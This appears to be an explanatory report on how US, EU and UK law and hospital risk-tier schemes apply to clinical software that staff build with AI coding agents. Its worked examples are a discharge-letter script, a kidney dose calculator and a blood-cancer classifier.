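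Tool C would fit this definition if a laboratory with a high-complexity certificate developed it. The laboratory could share the tool with other laboratories that hold this certificate and have the same parent corporation. If it gave the tool to an unrelated hospital, even for free, the test would no longer be an LDT under the bill, because only the developing laboratory and those sister laboratories may perform an LDT. FDA could then treat the test as a device.

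Two years after enactment, every LDT in clinical use would need a "reasonable assurance" of both analytical and clinical validity. That would fill the gap FDA identified, but the requirement is not very demanding, since a laboratory could document a single kind of evidence, such as case studies or published literature. According to Covington's *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act (Enhancing CLIA Act) of 2026* (2026), laboratories would also have to enter their tests in a central CMS database. They would have five days to report a death caused by an inaccurate result and would report other serious harm quarterly. These reporting duties would begin only when the laboratory learns of the harm. The laboratory may never find out if Tool C fails to flag a cancer and the patient is diagnosed months later at another hospital.

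The bill also has a weakness that matters particularly for AI. A laboratory could obtain an optional "supplemental affirmation" that its test is valid, and approval by New York State would count as one. CMS could not then open a review of the test's validity for the purposes the affirmation covers, and affirmations do not normally expire. That may be acceptable for a chemical method that stays the same for years, but a classifier's performance can drift, so an affirmation from the first year would be weak evidence that the test is still valid in the fifth.

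The House referred the bill to two committees. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and a member would then have to reintroduce it.

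## How do the EU and the UK treat software that a hospital makes for itself?

A hospital in the European Union may make its own medical devices without outside approval if it meets a list of conditions. Most of these conditions are duties of the hospital, so a tool the hospital doesn't know about cannot meet them.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), defines a medical device by what its manufacturer intends it for, and expressly includes software. A related law, the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), covers products for testing samples from the body. A company selling either kind of product needs a CE marking, which declares that the product meets EU requirements. For most software, the company must first satisfy a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses devices. In December 2025,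 only 51 notified bodies covered medical devices and 19 covered diagnostics, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

Article 5(5) of each regulation exempts hospitals from this process for in-house devices, which are made and used within a single health institution. The main explanation of the rule is *Guidance on the health institution exemption under Article 5(5)* (2023) by the MDCG, a group of national regulators. It gives software that a hospital develops for its own professionals as an example of an in-house device. The guidance is not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the regulations mean. Laboratories count as health institutions, but countries may differ on who else does, which could affect a doctor practising alone.

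An in-house device must still meet the safety and performance requirements in Annex I of the relevant regulation. For software, these include managing risks, preventing unauthorised access, and verifying and validating the program throughout its life. The risks include user errors, so the hospital would have to consider what Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, does when somebody leaves the weight box empty.

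### The conditions, one by one

The device must stay within one legal entity. An entity may include several hospitals, and a single building may house several entities. Staff can use the software remotely, but the MDCG holds that a device used outside the entity at any point in its life cannot count as in-house. If the nurse emails Tool B to a friend at a hospital run by another organisation, even the nurse's own hospital could lose the exemption.

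Patients cannot use an in-house device at home either. The guidance excludes applications in which patients outside the institution enter medical data that a professional then uses. Norway is not in the EU but applies the MDR. The exemption would therefore probably not have covered Nassehi's chatbot, which questioned patients before online consultations, if the chatbot was a medical device at all.

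Hospitals may, however, share a written procedure for making a device, because the MDCG does not regard the procedure as a device. Coding agents make this distinction rather strange, because the nurse could send the friend the instructions for Tool B instead of the program, and an agent at the other hospital could turn them into a working calculator within minutes. The second hospital would arguably have made its own device, so it would have to meet every condition itself. It would also need its own tests, since the agent might write different code.

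The hospital must make and use the device under a quality management system, a documented way of assigning responsibility, managing risks, controlling changes and correcting faults. The system can cover only the departments involved. A laboratory must also comply with EN ISO 15189, the international quality standard for medical laboratories, or with national rules where these apply. The MDCG warns that the standard alone is not enough, because it does not cover how a laboratory manufactures devices.

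Many well-run projects would have trouble with the condition on equivalent products. The hospital must justify in writing that no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' specific needs well enough. The MDCG gives the example of a hospital that treats children when the available CE-marked devices are meant for adults. The hospital should search the market before it builds anything and repeat the search regularly. If a suitable product appears later, the hospital should start moving to it.

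The needs in question are those of a patient group, but most staff-built tools exist because they save staff time. A device made purely for financial reasons does not qualify, so Tool B's builder would need a better argument than the price of commercial software, such as evidence that the available calculators perform badly for very light patients.

The hospital must also publish a declaration with its name and address, the details needed to identify each device, and a statement that the devices meet Annex I or a reasoned explanation of where they do not. The MDCG's model form has a row for each device, including its risk class and purpose. A patient could check such a list for a calculator used on a ward. The US has no comparable requirement, and a practitioner who builds a device for use in their own practice does not have to tell FDA.

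The hospital must support the declaration with documentation of the device's design, manufacturing process and intended purpose, and evidence that it works. A regulator can ask to see this documentation and the hospital's justification for making the device. For a vibe-coded tool, the manufacturing process is largely a conversation with a model. Ong and colleagues advise clinicians to record which model they used and to save their key prompts and a snapshot of the code at each milestone. These records would be a good start, but a regulator would also want the test results.

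The hospital must also review experience from clinical use and correct any problems. It needs a procedure for recording incidents, and national law may require it to report some of them. The exemption does not cover manufacturing on an "industrial scale", a term neither regulation defines. Running many samples through an in-house test does not automatically count as industrial-scale manufacturing.

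An unsanctioned tool may happen to stay within one legal entity, but it fails nearly all the other conditions, however good its code is. The nurse could write excellent documentation and test every threshold, but the hospital has to run the quality system and publish the declaration. The EU exemption belongs to the institution, whereas the US exemption for people who build devices for their own practice belongs to the practitioner.

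A medical tool that does not meet the conditions of Article 5(5) is an ordinary device without a CE marking. The hospital may not use it unless another legal route applies, such as a formal clinical investigation. Petersson and Holmén make a similar point about the Swedish physicians who used ChatGPT for clinical work, since ChatGPT had not been through the EU's assessment either.

### Dates and the proposed reform

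The MDR's version of these rules has applied in full since May 26, 2021. The IVDR's version is taking effect in stages. Annex I and the ban on transfers have applied since May 2022, and most other conditions since May 2024. Until December 31, 2030, laboratories do not have to show that no equivalent product exists.

That last duty may never take effect, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to remove it from the IVDR. The European laboratory federation EFLM lists the removal among the proposal's key improvements. Hospitals would still have to justify devices under the MDR, but they could keep making and using one for up to ten years after learning that a product on the market meets the same need.

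Ten years is a long time for software, and the period would start only when the hospital "becomes aware" of the alternative, which gives it little reason to look. But forcing a ward to abandon a well-tested calculator as soon as a vendor offers something similar would not obviously make patients safer.

The proposal would also let a hospital transfer an in-house device to another health institution if public health, patient safety or patient health justifies it. Both institutions would have to keep the device traceable, and the receiving one would report incidents to the maker. The nurse's hospital could then share Tool B openly with its neighbour, and an error found in one hospital could be corrected in both. The documentation would be simpler, with no separate account of the manufacturing facility, but national authorities would keep their right to inspect.

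None of this is law yet. The national governments had almost finished their first reading of the text by June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026). RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the Parliament's health committee has since approved amendments that largely keep the Commission's text. The full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the governments then have to agree on a common text, so the current conditions still apply to a hospital building a tool now.

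### Does the AI Act treat an in-house device as high-risk?

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. These duties include managing risks throughout the system's life, using representative training and test data, keeping logs and arranging human oversight. Under Article 6(1), AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the law covering that product requires an outside conformity assessment.

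Article 5(5) exempts in-house devices from outside assessment, whatever their risk class. On the wording of Article 6(1), a cancer classifier that a hospital makes for itself is therefore not high-risk, while the same classifier from a company usually would be, even though both pose the same danger to patients. Article 6(1) applies only if the product "is required" to undergo assessment, which is hard to reconcile with the possible argument that the test should depend on the kind of device and not on who made it.

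The exemption applies only while the hospital meets all the conditions. If a laboratory runs its classifier without a quality system or a declaration, Article 5(5) no longer exempts the classifier, and a notified body must assess it like any commercial product. The classifier then also becomes high-risk. A hospital that doesn't know about the tool could therefore face far heavier duties than one that declared it properly.

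Annex III of the EU AI Act lists uses that are high-risk regardless of any medical device assessment, including triage of patients in emergency care. A hospital that builds a model to rank patients in its emergency department cannot use the in-house exemption for medical devices to avoid the Act's duties for high-risk systems, because the Act also covers developers that put a system into service for their own use.

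These duties do not apply yet. The amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device reform could change this again by moving both device regulations to a different part of the AI Act's annex. The high-risk duties would then no longer apply to devices directly, but the European Commission would have to take them into account when writing detailed rules for AI devices. The Council of the European Union reports that several governments support a single set of rules for medical AI, although some want broader powers to add requirements specific to it.

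### Classifying the three tools

| Tool | Is it a device? | Class if a company sold it | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, drafts discharge letters | Probably not while it only summarises | None; at least IIa if it informs treatment | No, unless it becomes a device that needs outside assessment |
| B, calculates kidney doses | Yes, under the MDR | IIa or higher | No, because it is not an AI system |
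| C, flags possible blood cancer | Yes, under the IVDR | C | Not while it meets Article 5(5) |

Medical devices run from class I, the lowest risk, through IIa and IIb to III. Diagnostics run from A to D.

Tool A's classification is the least certain. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a device, but a language model that summarises a hospital stay selects what the next doctor will see. As in the US, the tool looks like an administrative aid if it only summarises, but much more like a device if it suggests changes to treatment.

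The hospital could then use the in-house route even though it did not make the language model, because combining existing products into a new device counts as manufacturing. But the MDCG expects hospitals to evaluate and document critical changes, and a hospital can do this only if it learns when the supplier changes the model.

Tool B is more clearly a medical device under EU law than in the US. In *Snitem* (2017), the Court of Justice held that prescribing software is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses, even though it does not act on the body. A program that selects the dose is very close to that. Under the MDR's classification rule, software that provides information for treatment decisions is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm and class III if it could cause death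 or irreversible harm, so the class depends largely on the drug.

The EU has no equivalent of the US exclusion for software whose basis a clinician can independently review. Showing the formula and the row of the dosing table would make Tool B safer, but would not take it out of device law. The AI Act does not treat a program that only follows fixed rules as an AI system. Although the coding agent wrote Tool B, the formula and the dosing table came from people, and the calculator applies them without inferring anything, so it is not an AI system under the Act.

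Tool C falls under the IVDR because it interprets measurements of blood samples. Products for screening or diagnosing cancer are in class C, so a company would need a notified body. The laboratory that built the tool does not need one if it complies with Article 5(5). Many commercial blood analysers already flag suspicious cells, so if the 2030 condition takes effect, the laboratory might struggle to show that it needs its own classifier.

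The EU requires less documentation for Tool C than for Tool B. The MDR's documentation condition applies to every in-house device, but the IVDR's applies only to class D devices unless national law extends it. A sensible laboratory would prepare the same documentation anyway, because it must declare that Tool C meets Annex I.

The contrast with American laboratories is sharper. After the Texas decision, a US laboratory can argue that Tool C is part of a professional service and not a device. In the EU, Tool C is a device, and the laboratory has to meet conditions to qualify for an exemption.

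### Product liability from December 9, 2026

EU countries must bring a new Product Liability Directive into national law by December 9, 2026. It replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive states that software is a product, which had been in doubt.

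The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive can probably apply to software that a hospital makes for itself, because its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. It is less clear whether the hospital puts the tool into service "in the course of a commercial activity", since much European hospital care is publicly funded and free to patients.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under the old rules in *Veedfald* (2001). A Danish hospital prepared a donated kidney for transplant with a defective fluid from another hospital's pharmacy, which made the kidney unusable. The public authority that ran both hospitals argued that it had never put the fluid into circulation and had not made it for an economic purpose. The court rejected both arguments, even though taxpayers funded the treatment and the patient paid nothing. The new directive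 uses different words, so a hospital could ask a court to reconsider, but *Veedfald* suggests that providing free care will not by itself protect a hospital from liability.

A hospital that builds Tool B is both its manufacturer and its user, which changes the hospital's legal position. In *Dutrueux* (2011), a heated mattress burned a patient during surgery in France. The court held that the old directive did not govern the liability of a hospital that had only used somebody else's product, although national law could still hold the hospital liable.

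Suppose Tool B fills in 70 kg for the 45 kg woman and the overdose injures her. A court must presume that the calculator was defective if she shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury. This would be fairly easy to show for an unsanctioned tool that never had a risk assessment. The court must also presume a defect if the hospital refuses to disclose relevant evidence, and the hospital may have none to disclose. The hospital can also be liable for failing to supply an update needed for safety, which would be a serious problem if a ward were still using an old dosing table after the nurse who built the calculator had left.

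The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A clinician who publishes a calculator's code for free may therefore be exempt, but a hospital that then uses the code on patients would have a weaker claim to the exemption. US product liability law is much less likely to apply to a hospital's own tool.

### Great Britain and Northern Ireland

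Great Britain never adopted the MDR and still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which came from older EU directives. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. According to Ong and colleagues, the agency's test for software is again whether its purpose is medical, such as diagnosing or treating an illness. Ong and colleagues, most of whom work in the UK, write that device rules "likely apply" to patient-facing tools and clinical risk calculators.

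The British regulations mainly cover devices that a manufacturer places on the market. The MHRA has taken the view that a hospital does not do this when it makes a device and uses it only on its own patients within the same legal entity. The hospital then does not have to mark the device, publish a declaration or prove that nothing equivalent is on the market. The regulations can apply if it gives the tool to another NHS trust, even for free. The government consulted in 2021 on attaching conditions to in-house manufacture and has been rewriting device law in stages, so a hospital should check the current text before relying on this.

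Northern Ireland follows the EU regulations under the Windsor Framework, its post-Brexit trade arrangement. A hospital in Belfast therefore has to meet Article 5(5) to use a calculator it made itself, while a hospital in Liverpool does not. The EU's proposed reform would also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a UK government memorandum.

In England, the NHS clinical safety standards fill much of the gap. DCB0129 applies to whoever makes a health IT system, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that puts it into use. Both are mandatory in the NHS, whether or not the software is a medical device or contains AI. A hospital that builds Tool B has to meet both.

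Each standard requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician with suitable training in managing risk. The maker and the user must each keep a hazard log, which records what could go wrong, how it could harm a patient and what prevents it. They also write a clinical safety case, in which they use evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. A hospital that is both maker and user can use much of the same work for both standards, but it still has to consider how the tool was built and how the ward will use it.

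An entry for Tool B might begin with the hazard "dose too high for a light patient" and list as a cause that the calculator assumes 70 kg, without warning, when the weight is left blank. The safety officer would rate the severity and likelihood of harm, and combine them into a risk score from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable. The obvious control is to make the calculator reject a blank weight, and the log should reference the test that shows it does. A later request to fetch weights from the patient record would reopen the entry, because the recorded weight might be two years old.

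Much of this work would have caught the failures described earlier, provided that somebody thought of the hazard. But it could easily take several weeks for a tool built in an afternoon. A nurse would also need help from a safety officer, who may already have a queue of larger systems, and so would be strongly tempted not to mention the tool.

Tool A, the junior doctor's script for drafting discharge letters, needs the same treatment. In its 2025 guidance on AI scribes, which turn recorded consultations into notes, NHS England advised that a product that uses generative AI to summarise is likely to be a medical device. Applying that reasoning to discharge letters would be stricter than the US approach probably is. An in-house version may still fall outside the MHRA's rules, but it would be a health IT system under the NHS standards from the first letter it drafted for a real patient.

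Ong and colleagues suggest that British clinicians who build software with AI start with NHS England's Digital Technology Assessment Criteria. A nurse who has built a working calculator with AI, and has no record of the work except the chat history, would first have to find the hospital's clinical safety officer.

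## How can the amount of oversight be matched to the risk of a tool?

The usual approach is to sort tools into tiers by risk and attach heavier duties to the higher tiers. This lets a hospital avoid spending weeks on full safety reviews of staff-built rota planners while still checking dose calculators for errors such as a wrong threshold. Parkview Health in Indiana already sorts its AI tools into high, medium and low risk, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*. In 2026, Ong and colleagues (April) and Alqheedan and Alzughaibi (July) published tiers specifically for software that clinicians build with AI.

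### Three tiers, by user and purpose

Ong and colleagues sort a tool by who uses it and what for:

- **Tier 1, personal tools.** The tool is for the builder's own use, involves no patient data and has no bearing on clinical decisions. The builder tests it and keeps a log of the prompts, comments in the code and earlier versions. Nobody else has to review it or know about it.
- **Tier 2, team tools.** A team or department uses the tool for administration or workflow, such as scheduling, and it affects care only indirectly. A second person reviews the logic, a named person maintains the tool, and the builder notifies the IT or information governance team, particularly if the tool connects to the hospital network.
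- **Tier 3, tools for patients or clinical decisions.** The tool is for patients, handles identifiable data, or could directly influence a clinical decision. It needs formal validation and an institutional review before anyone uses it in practice. The builder also needs full development records, including a list of every outside component in the program. Device law will probably apply.

The scheme is inconsistent about what Tiers 2 and 3 require, so a hospital that adopts it will have to choose which requirements to apply. The text calls for a second reviewer in Tier 2, but the summary table lists only testing by the builder, with or without a professional developer. For Tier 3, the table lists a professional developer's input as "required" in one row and "highly recommended" in another.

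The Tier 2 placement is also doubtful for one example, an image segmentation tool, which outlines structures such as organs on a scan. In the United States, software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for the decision support exclusion, so Tier 2 would be too low if doctors used the outlines to treat patients.

### Four tiers, by the riskiest answer

The scheme from Alqheedan and Alzughaibi, called VIBE-HI, has four tiers from Green to Red. A tool's tier depends on four questions:

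- Does the tool involve PHI?
- Does its output inform a treatment decision?
- Can the clinician independently verify the output?
- Does it affect an individual or an institution?

The riskiest answer determines the tier. A tool that handles any PHI is at least Orange. A tool is Red if it directly influences treatment and a clinician may act on its output without verifying it. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi chose this rule so that several low-risk answers could not offset a high-risk one. They argue that too little oversight of a clinical tool is worse than too much.

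| Tier | Typical tool | What the clinician may do | Main checks | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Personal study aid | Build a prototype for personal use | Prompt log, basic security | The individual |
| Yellow | Departmental dashboard without PHI | Build it, with peer review | Also security scans and a check of outside packages | The department |
| Orange | Departmental tool that uses PHI | Build it together with a software engineer | Also formal testing and a HIPAA check | A named clinician and a named engineer |
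| Red | Treatment advice linked to the patient record | Write the requirements only | Engineers write and validate the code to the full medical device standard | The institution signs off |

The Red rule has two versions. In the text, a tool must directly influence treatment to be Red, but in the table of criteria, acting on unverified output is enough. A rota planner whose results nobody checks would be Yellow according to the text but Red according to the table.

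Even the milder version, which has four questions with two answers each, puts 12 of the 16 possible combinations of answers in the upper tiers (4 in Red and 8 in Orange). Alqheedan and Alzughaibi point out that most published clinician-built tools are Green or Yellow, but a tool that informs treatment cannot be either.

### The three quality measures

Once a tool has a tier, VIBE-HI sets a standard for its code using three measures, each with a threshold that rises with the tier:

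- **Code provenance transparency** is the record of prompts, model versions, intermediate outputs and human edits. Green requires a log, and Red a complete, signed audit trail.
- **Comprehension coverage** is the share of the code that the owner can explain at a review. Green requires a "high" share of a small program. Red requires 100%, with engineers as the owners.
- **Hallucination resilience** is how safely the tool fails if the AI has invented a package, a function or a piece of logic. Green requires basic checks. Red requires full adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make the tool fail, and formal verification, which uses mathematical methods to prove that code meets its specification.

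The only number among these thresholds is 100%. Suppose Tool B, the kidney dose calculator, has 12 functions and the nurse can explain nine of them. Its coverage is 75%, and the invented default weight could be in one of the other three. A reviewer could not tell from the scheme whether 75% is enough for Orange.

Even the Green threshold requires builders to be able to explain a high share of their code. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi define vibe coding strictly, as building without reviewing the code. A clinician who has never looked at the code can hardly explain a high share of it, so a tool built this way would fail at Green unless the builder went back and studied the code.

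The measures also suit AI-written code better than tools that contain a model. For example, Tool A, the discharge letter script, could score 100% for comprehension coverage and still draft faulty letters.

Many hospitals would struggle with the record-keeping. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi cite a 2025 survey of 650 hospital leaders in which only 22% were confident of producing a complete AI audit trail within 30 days. Hospitals should check the scheme's legal requirements before copying them into a policy. Some of its HIPAA duties, such as restoring systems within 72 hours of an incident, come from a rule the government had only proposed. The scheme also gives August 2027 as the date for the EU's high-risk duties on AI in medical devices, but the EU has since postponed them by a year.

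### The four worked applications

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi apply VIBE-HI to one example for each tier:

- **Green:** Meyer's proteomics application. It used de-identified research data and had no direct effect on clinical decisions, so a prompt log and basic security are enough.
- **Yellow:** published teaching tools, including some on kidney disease. They contain no PHI and make no clinical claims, but many learners or patients may use them. They need peer review, security scans and a departmental owner.
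- **Orange:** the laser eye surgery nomogram, because its output directly informs the surgeon's settings. It needs a code review with an engineer, tests for invented formulas and wrong units, and an assessment of whether it is a medical device, which could raise it to Red.
- **Red:** an invented system that reads live patient records and gives treatment advice that clinicians may follow unchecked. Engineers would have to build it.

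The methods section describes all four examples as published, real-world tools, but the Red one is hypothetical, so the tier with the heaviest duties was not tested on a real tool. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi also chose and scored the examples themselves. They accept that this shows only that the scheme can be applied and used to tell tools apart, not that it makes anyone safer.

### The example tools under both schemes

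An asterisk in this table marks a placement by the scheme's own creators. The others follow from applying the published rules.

| Tool | Ong and colleagues | VIBE-HI |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, drafts discharge letters | Tier 3 | Orange, or Red if doctors sign letters unread |
| Tool B, calculates kidney doses | Tier 3 | Red, or Orange if the nurse verifies each answer |
| Tool C, flags possible blood cancer | Tier 3 | Orange, or Red if the laboratory relies on a missing flag |
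| Eye-clinic calculator that counts weeks | Tier 1* | Orange |
| Teaching tool that patients use | Tier 3 | Yellow* |

Tool A sends out patients' notes, which is enough to place it in Tier 3 and Orange. Both schemes are more permissive here than Healthy Debate, which would bar vibe-coded tools from all patient data.

Tool B is in Tier 3 because it directly influences a dose, even if nobody enters a name. Its VIBE-HI tier depends on what counts as verification. Anyone can check the calculator by hand, but the nurse built it to avoid doing so. If the answer only has to be verifiable, Tool B is Orange. If the nurse must actually verify it, Tool B is probably Red, and the nurse would not be allowed to write the code at all.

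That would be a heavy restriction on a short piece of arithmetic. *Software engineers develop better clinical applications than physicists with coding skills* (Moseley, Park and Wang, 2026) debates whether it is worthwhile. Douglas Moseley, a medical physicist who used to develop software, argues that having to explain the requirements to an engineer is a safeguard, because it exposes assumptions that the clinician has never written down. The engineer might well ask what happens if the weight is missing. Yang Kyun Park, who leads in-house software development at a cancer department in Texas, replies that the clinic has to repeat this explanation at every update, which discourages even necessary updates. Park has a point about Tool B, where the most likely update is a new dosing table.

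Tool C handles identifiable blood results, so it is in Tier 3 and at least Orange. A specialist checks every flagged sample under the microscope, but nobody checks unflagged samples with the same urgency. If the laboratory stopped examining unflagged samples under the microscope, it would be acting on unverified output, and Tool C should then be Red.

The two schemes differ most in how they classify real tools. Ong and colleagues put their eye-clinic calculator in Tier 1, but VIBE-HI would rate it at least Orange because its count informs a treatment decision, the timing of the next injection. The calculator would then need an engineer and two named owners, although it took only fifteen minutes to build. For the teaching tools, Ong and colleagues' scheme is the stricter one. It puts anything patient-facing in Tier 3, whereas VIBE-HI has no question about whether patients use the tool.

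### Severity, reversibility and other ways to grade

Neither scheme considers how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. A week count and a chemotherapy dose can both influence treatment directly, but an error in the dose is far more likely to kill. EU device law distinguishes between them because a tool's class depends on how serious the harm could be. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models*, a 2026 framework for intensive care, also bases its three tiers on the possible harm and on whether doctors can reverse the decision. Adding these two criteria to either scheme would separate a version of Tool B for a mild antibiotic from one for a blood thinner.

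The automatic Orange for PHI has a similar weakness. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, argues that rules based on data sensitivity do not account for what an AI agent could break. Hughes would consider whether people can undo an action, whether it changes a live record system, and how far its effects spread before anybody notices. A version of Tool B that can overwrite the patient record could do much more damage than one that only reads one creatinine value from it, though both involve PHI.

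An older scheme takes account of this difference. Cardan, Covington and Popple (2021), in *Code Wisely*, describe how medical physicists in Alabama assess in-house software, including spreadsheets. They score three things from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores:

risk number = population × intent × complexity

Population is the share of patients the tool affects. Intent is how directly it affects care, and tools that also write to a clinical database score highest. Complexity is how hard it would be for a reviewer to find an error.

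Tool B might score 4 for population, 7 for intent and 2 for complexity, which multiply to 56 out of a possible 1,000. If the ward later used it for every patient and had it write doses into the record, the scores might rise to 7, 9 and 5, which multiply to 315. The product makes the increase in risk easy to see, but multiplying also lets low scores offset a high one, which VIBE-HI forbids. A bed-scheduling tool used for every patient could score 7 × 4 × 2, which is also 56, though it is clearly less dangerous than a dose calculator. Cardan and colleagues reduce this problem by reviewing the code of every tool that informs clinical decisions, whatever its score.

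The newest alternative grades tools by how much they do without a person. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels:

- **A0:** gives information.
- **A1:** gives advice.
- **A2:** prepares an action that a person must approve each time.
- **A3:** carries out limited actions without approval in each case.
- **A4:** manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes.

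Tool B is only A1, while Tool C could be A3 if it reorders the laboratory's queue by itself. Under VIBE-HI, however, Tool B is probably the riskier of the two. Both orders are valid because the A levels measure autonomy and VIBE-HI measures how close a tool is to treatment, so a hospital that used only one scheme would overlook the risk that the other measures.

### Whether the tiers are reliable

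A tier is only useful if different assessors would assign the same tool to it. Nobody had tested this for either scheme at publication, and no later validation seems to have appeared. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi plan to refine their tiers over several rounds with a panel of experts, then measure how well assessors agree on a collection of real tools. They also call for long-term studies of whether tools under such a scheme cause fewer safety problems. Liu and Liu leave agreement between assessors, the burden on staff and the effect on care to independent evaluation.

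Agreement may be poor when one of the assessors built the tool. A nurse who is proud of Tool B could honestly describe its answers as "verifiable" and its effect on treatment as "indirect". VIBE-HI partly guards against this by sending the clinician's intake form to a committee that could correct the scores. Under Ong and colleagues' scheme, the builder of a Tier 1 tool notifies nobody, so a tool wrongly placed in Tier 1 stays there until someone happens to notice.

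Builders often test their own tools. *AI‐assisted software development for brachytherapy seed inventory management* describes a program for tracking the small radioactive seeds that doctors implant in tumours. The physicist who developed it and the staff who used it did all the functional testing by hand, partly during clinical use. No outside engineer reviewed the code, and there were no automated tests. The study reports these limits and warns other departments not to treat its code-quality scores as clinical validation.

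Moseley calls a lone vibe coder a single point of failure, because the same person defines the problem, designs the program and writes the tests. Park answers that the danger comes from poor process, not the coding method, and that even a tool built by prompting can be safe if it is small and someone independent reviews it. Both say an independent reviewer is needed, which Tier 1 lacks.

Medical physicists also disagree about whether AI authorship should itself lead to extra checks. *AI‐coded radiation therapy software requires unique quality assurance* (Witztum, Wang and Wang, 2026) presents both sides. Alon Witztum would ask which parts the AI wrote, with which model and prompts, and whether the tests were written before or after the code. Yi Wang responds that code and tests written by the same person can also share a mistake, and that independent testing is the remedy for both human and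 AI code. But Wang's main argument relies on manufacturers and regulators, and Witztum notes that an in-house tool has neither. Both want checks in proportion to risk, and Wang acknowledges that professional societies have not yet set a standard for in-house tools built with AI.

A hospital could avoid arguments about risk tiers by holding every tool to the same standard. *Quality Management for Radiation Oncology In-House Software Products* (Yoo, Antoine and colleagues, 2025) describes a department at Duke University that requires the same reviews, tests and documents for every in-house program before clinical use. A single standard is easier to manage in one specialist department than across a hospital where anyone can build a tool in an afternoon.

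### Tools that outgrow their tier

A tool's risk tier can become wrong as the tool comes into wider use. Cardan and colleagues give the example of software for a large research project on patient outcomes. The software has no immediate effect on care, but its errors could have a lasting impact if the department later uses the data to set clinical objectives. For this reason, they recommend reassessing a tool's risk regularly.

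Ong and colleagues expect this and want safeguards to increase as the tool develops. In their view, a move to a higher tier should prompt a review, not block the tool. Their eyedrop calendar is in Tier 2 and will need Tier 3 checks when patients start using it. But somebody has to notice the move. That is more likely with the calendar, which has a team and a planned pilot, than with Tool B, which changes tier when a nurse emails a file.

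The register that Alqheedan and Alzughaibi propose would help because it lists each tool's purpose, tier, owner and next review date. But a coding agent can connect a tool to patient records the day after a review, so a hospital could also list the changes that require a new assessment at once: a new user, a new source of data, permission to write to a record, or a new kind of decision.

### Strict rules and hidden tools

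The argument for strict tiers, that too much oversight does less harm than too little, assumes that builders comply. A tool hidden to avoid an Orange review gets no oversight. Suppose staff build 100 tools, each with a serious fault. If they submit 40 to a strict review that catches 90% of the faults, the hospital finds 36. If they submit 80 to a lighter review that catches 60%, it finds 48. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how the burden of a review affects what staff submit.

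Alqheedan and Alzughaibi concede that their rule may impose too much oversight on a minority of low-risk tools. They reply that VIBE-HI still allows simple tools with little paperwork and that the intake form takes minutes. This resolves the concern for study aids but not for the eye-clinic calculator, whose builder would still have to find an engineer after filling in the form.

In Chief Healthcare Executive's *Before ‘Shadow AI’ becomes the next Shadow IT* (2026), resident physicians Henry Bair and Mak Djulbegovic propose matching monitoring to risk, with occasional reruns for simple analyses and continuous monitoring for tools that make recommendations. They also argue that bans lead people to hide their AI use, so the approved route has to be the easiest one. Josephson (2026), in *AI governance has to follow the work*, adds that staff need help before a department comes to depend on an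 improvised tool.

The most useful help a hospital could give under VIBE-HI would be to provide the engineer. Orange is a reasonable condition for a tool like Tool B if the hospital assigns an engineer within a few days, but it is close to a ban if the nurse has to find one.

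## Which oversight approaches have worked?

Hospitals have tried blocking AI tools, supplying approved ones, pairing clinicians with engineers and asking staff to declare what they build. Stanford Medicine, Boston Children's Hospital and University Medicine Magdeburg in Germany have published figures on their approved AI systems, mostly on how many people use them and how much time users think the systems save. None of the three compared staff who had access with similar staff who did not. The evidence therefore shows more about which approaches a hospital can carry out than about which make patients safer.

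A hospital could judge an approach by five measures, each of which can mislead:

- **More tools disclosed.** A longer list may mean that staff have become more open, or only that they are building more.
- **Faster review.** A committee can cut its waiting time by checking less.
- **Defects caught before use.** This number means little unless the hospital also counts the defects that turn up later.
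- **Less unapproved use.** Surveys depend on staff admitting it, and network monitoring misses personal phones.
- **Fewer incidents.** This matters most to patients, but serious harm is rare, and a hospital that makes reporting easier will probably record more incidents at first.

The best evidence would come from a controlled comparison, such as a hospital opening a new review route on ten randomly chosen wards and comparing them with ten others. A before-and-after comparison is weaker because much else changes in a year, especially in AI. A single-site report can show that an approach is feasible, and an opinion can only suggest that it is worth trying.

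### Bans and network blocks

A ban usually combines a written rule with a filter that stops hospital computers from opening certain websites. According to ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), a US healthcare organisation blocked an AI tool for clinical decision support after discovering that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. A block is quick to set up and prevents more uploads from the hospital's network, but it cannot recover data already sent or stop the physician from opening the website on a phone.

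Nine in ten organisations across all industries block at least one generative AI application, according to BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025*. The doubling is hardly evidence that blocking works, but it does not prove that blocking fails, since violations would tend to rise as more people use AI.

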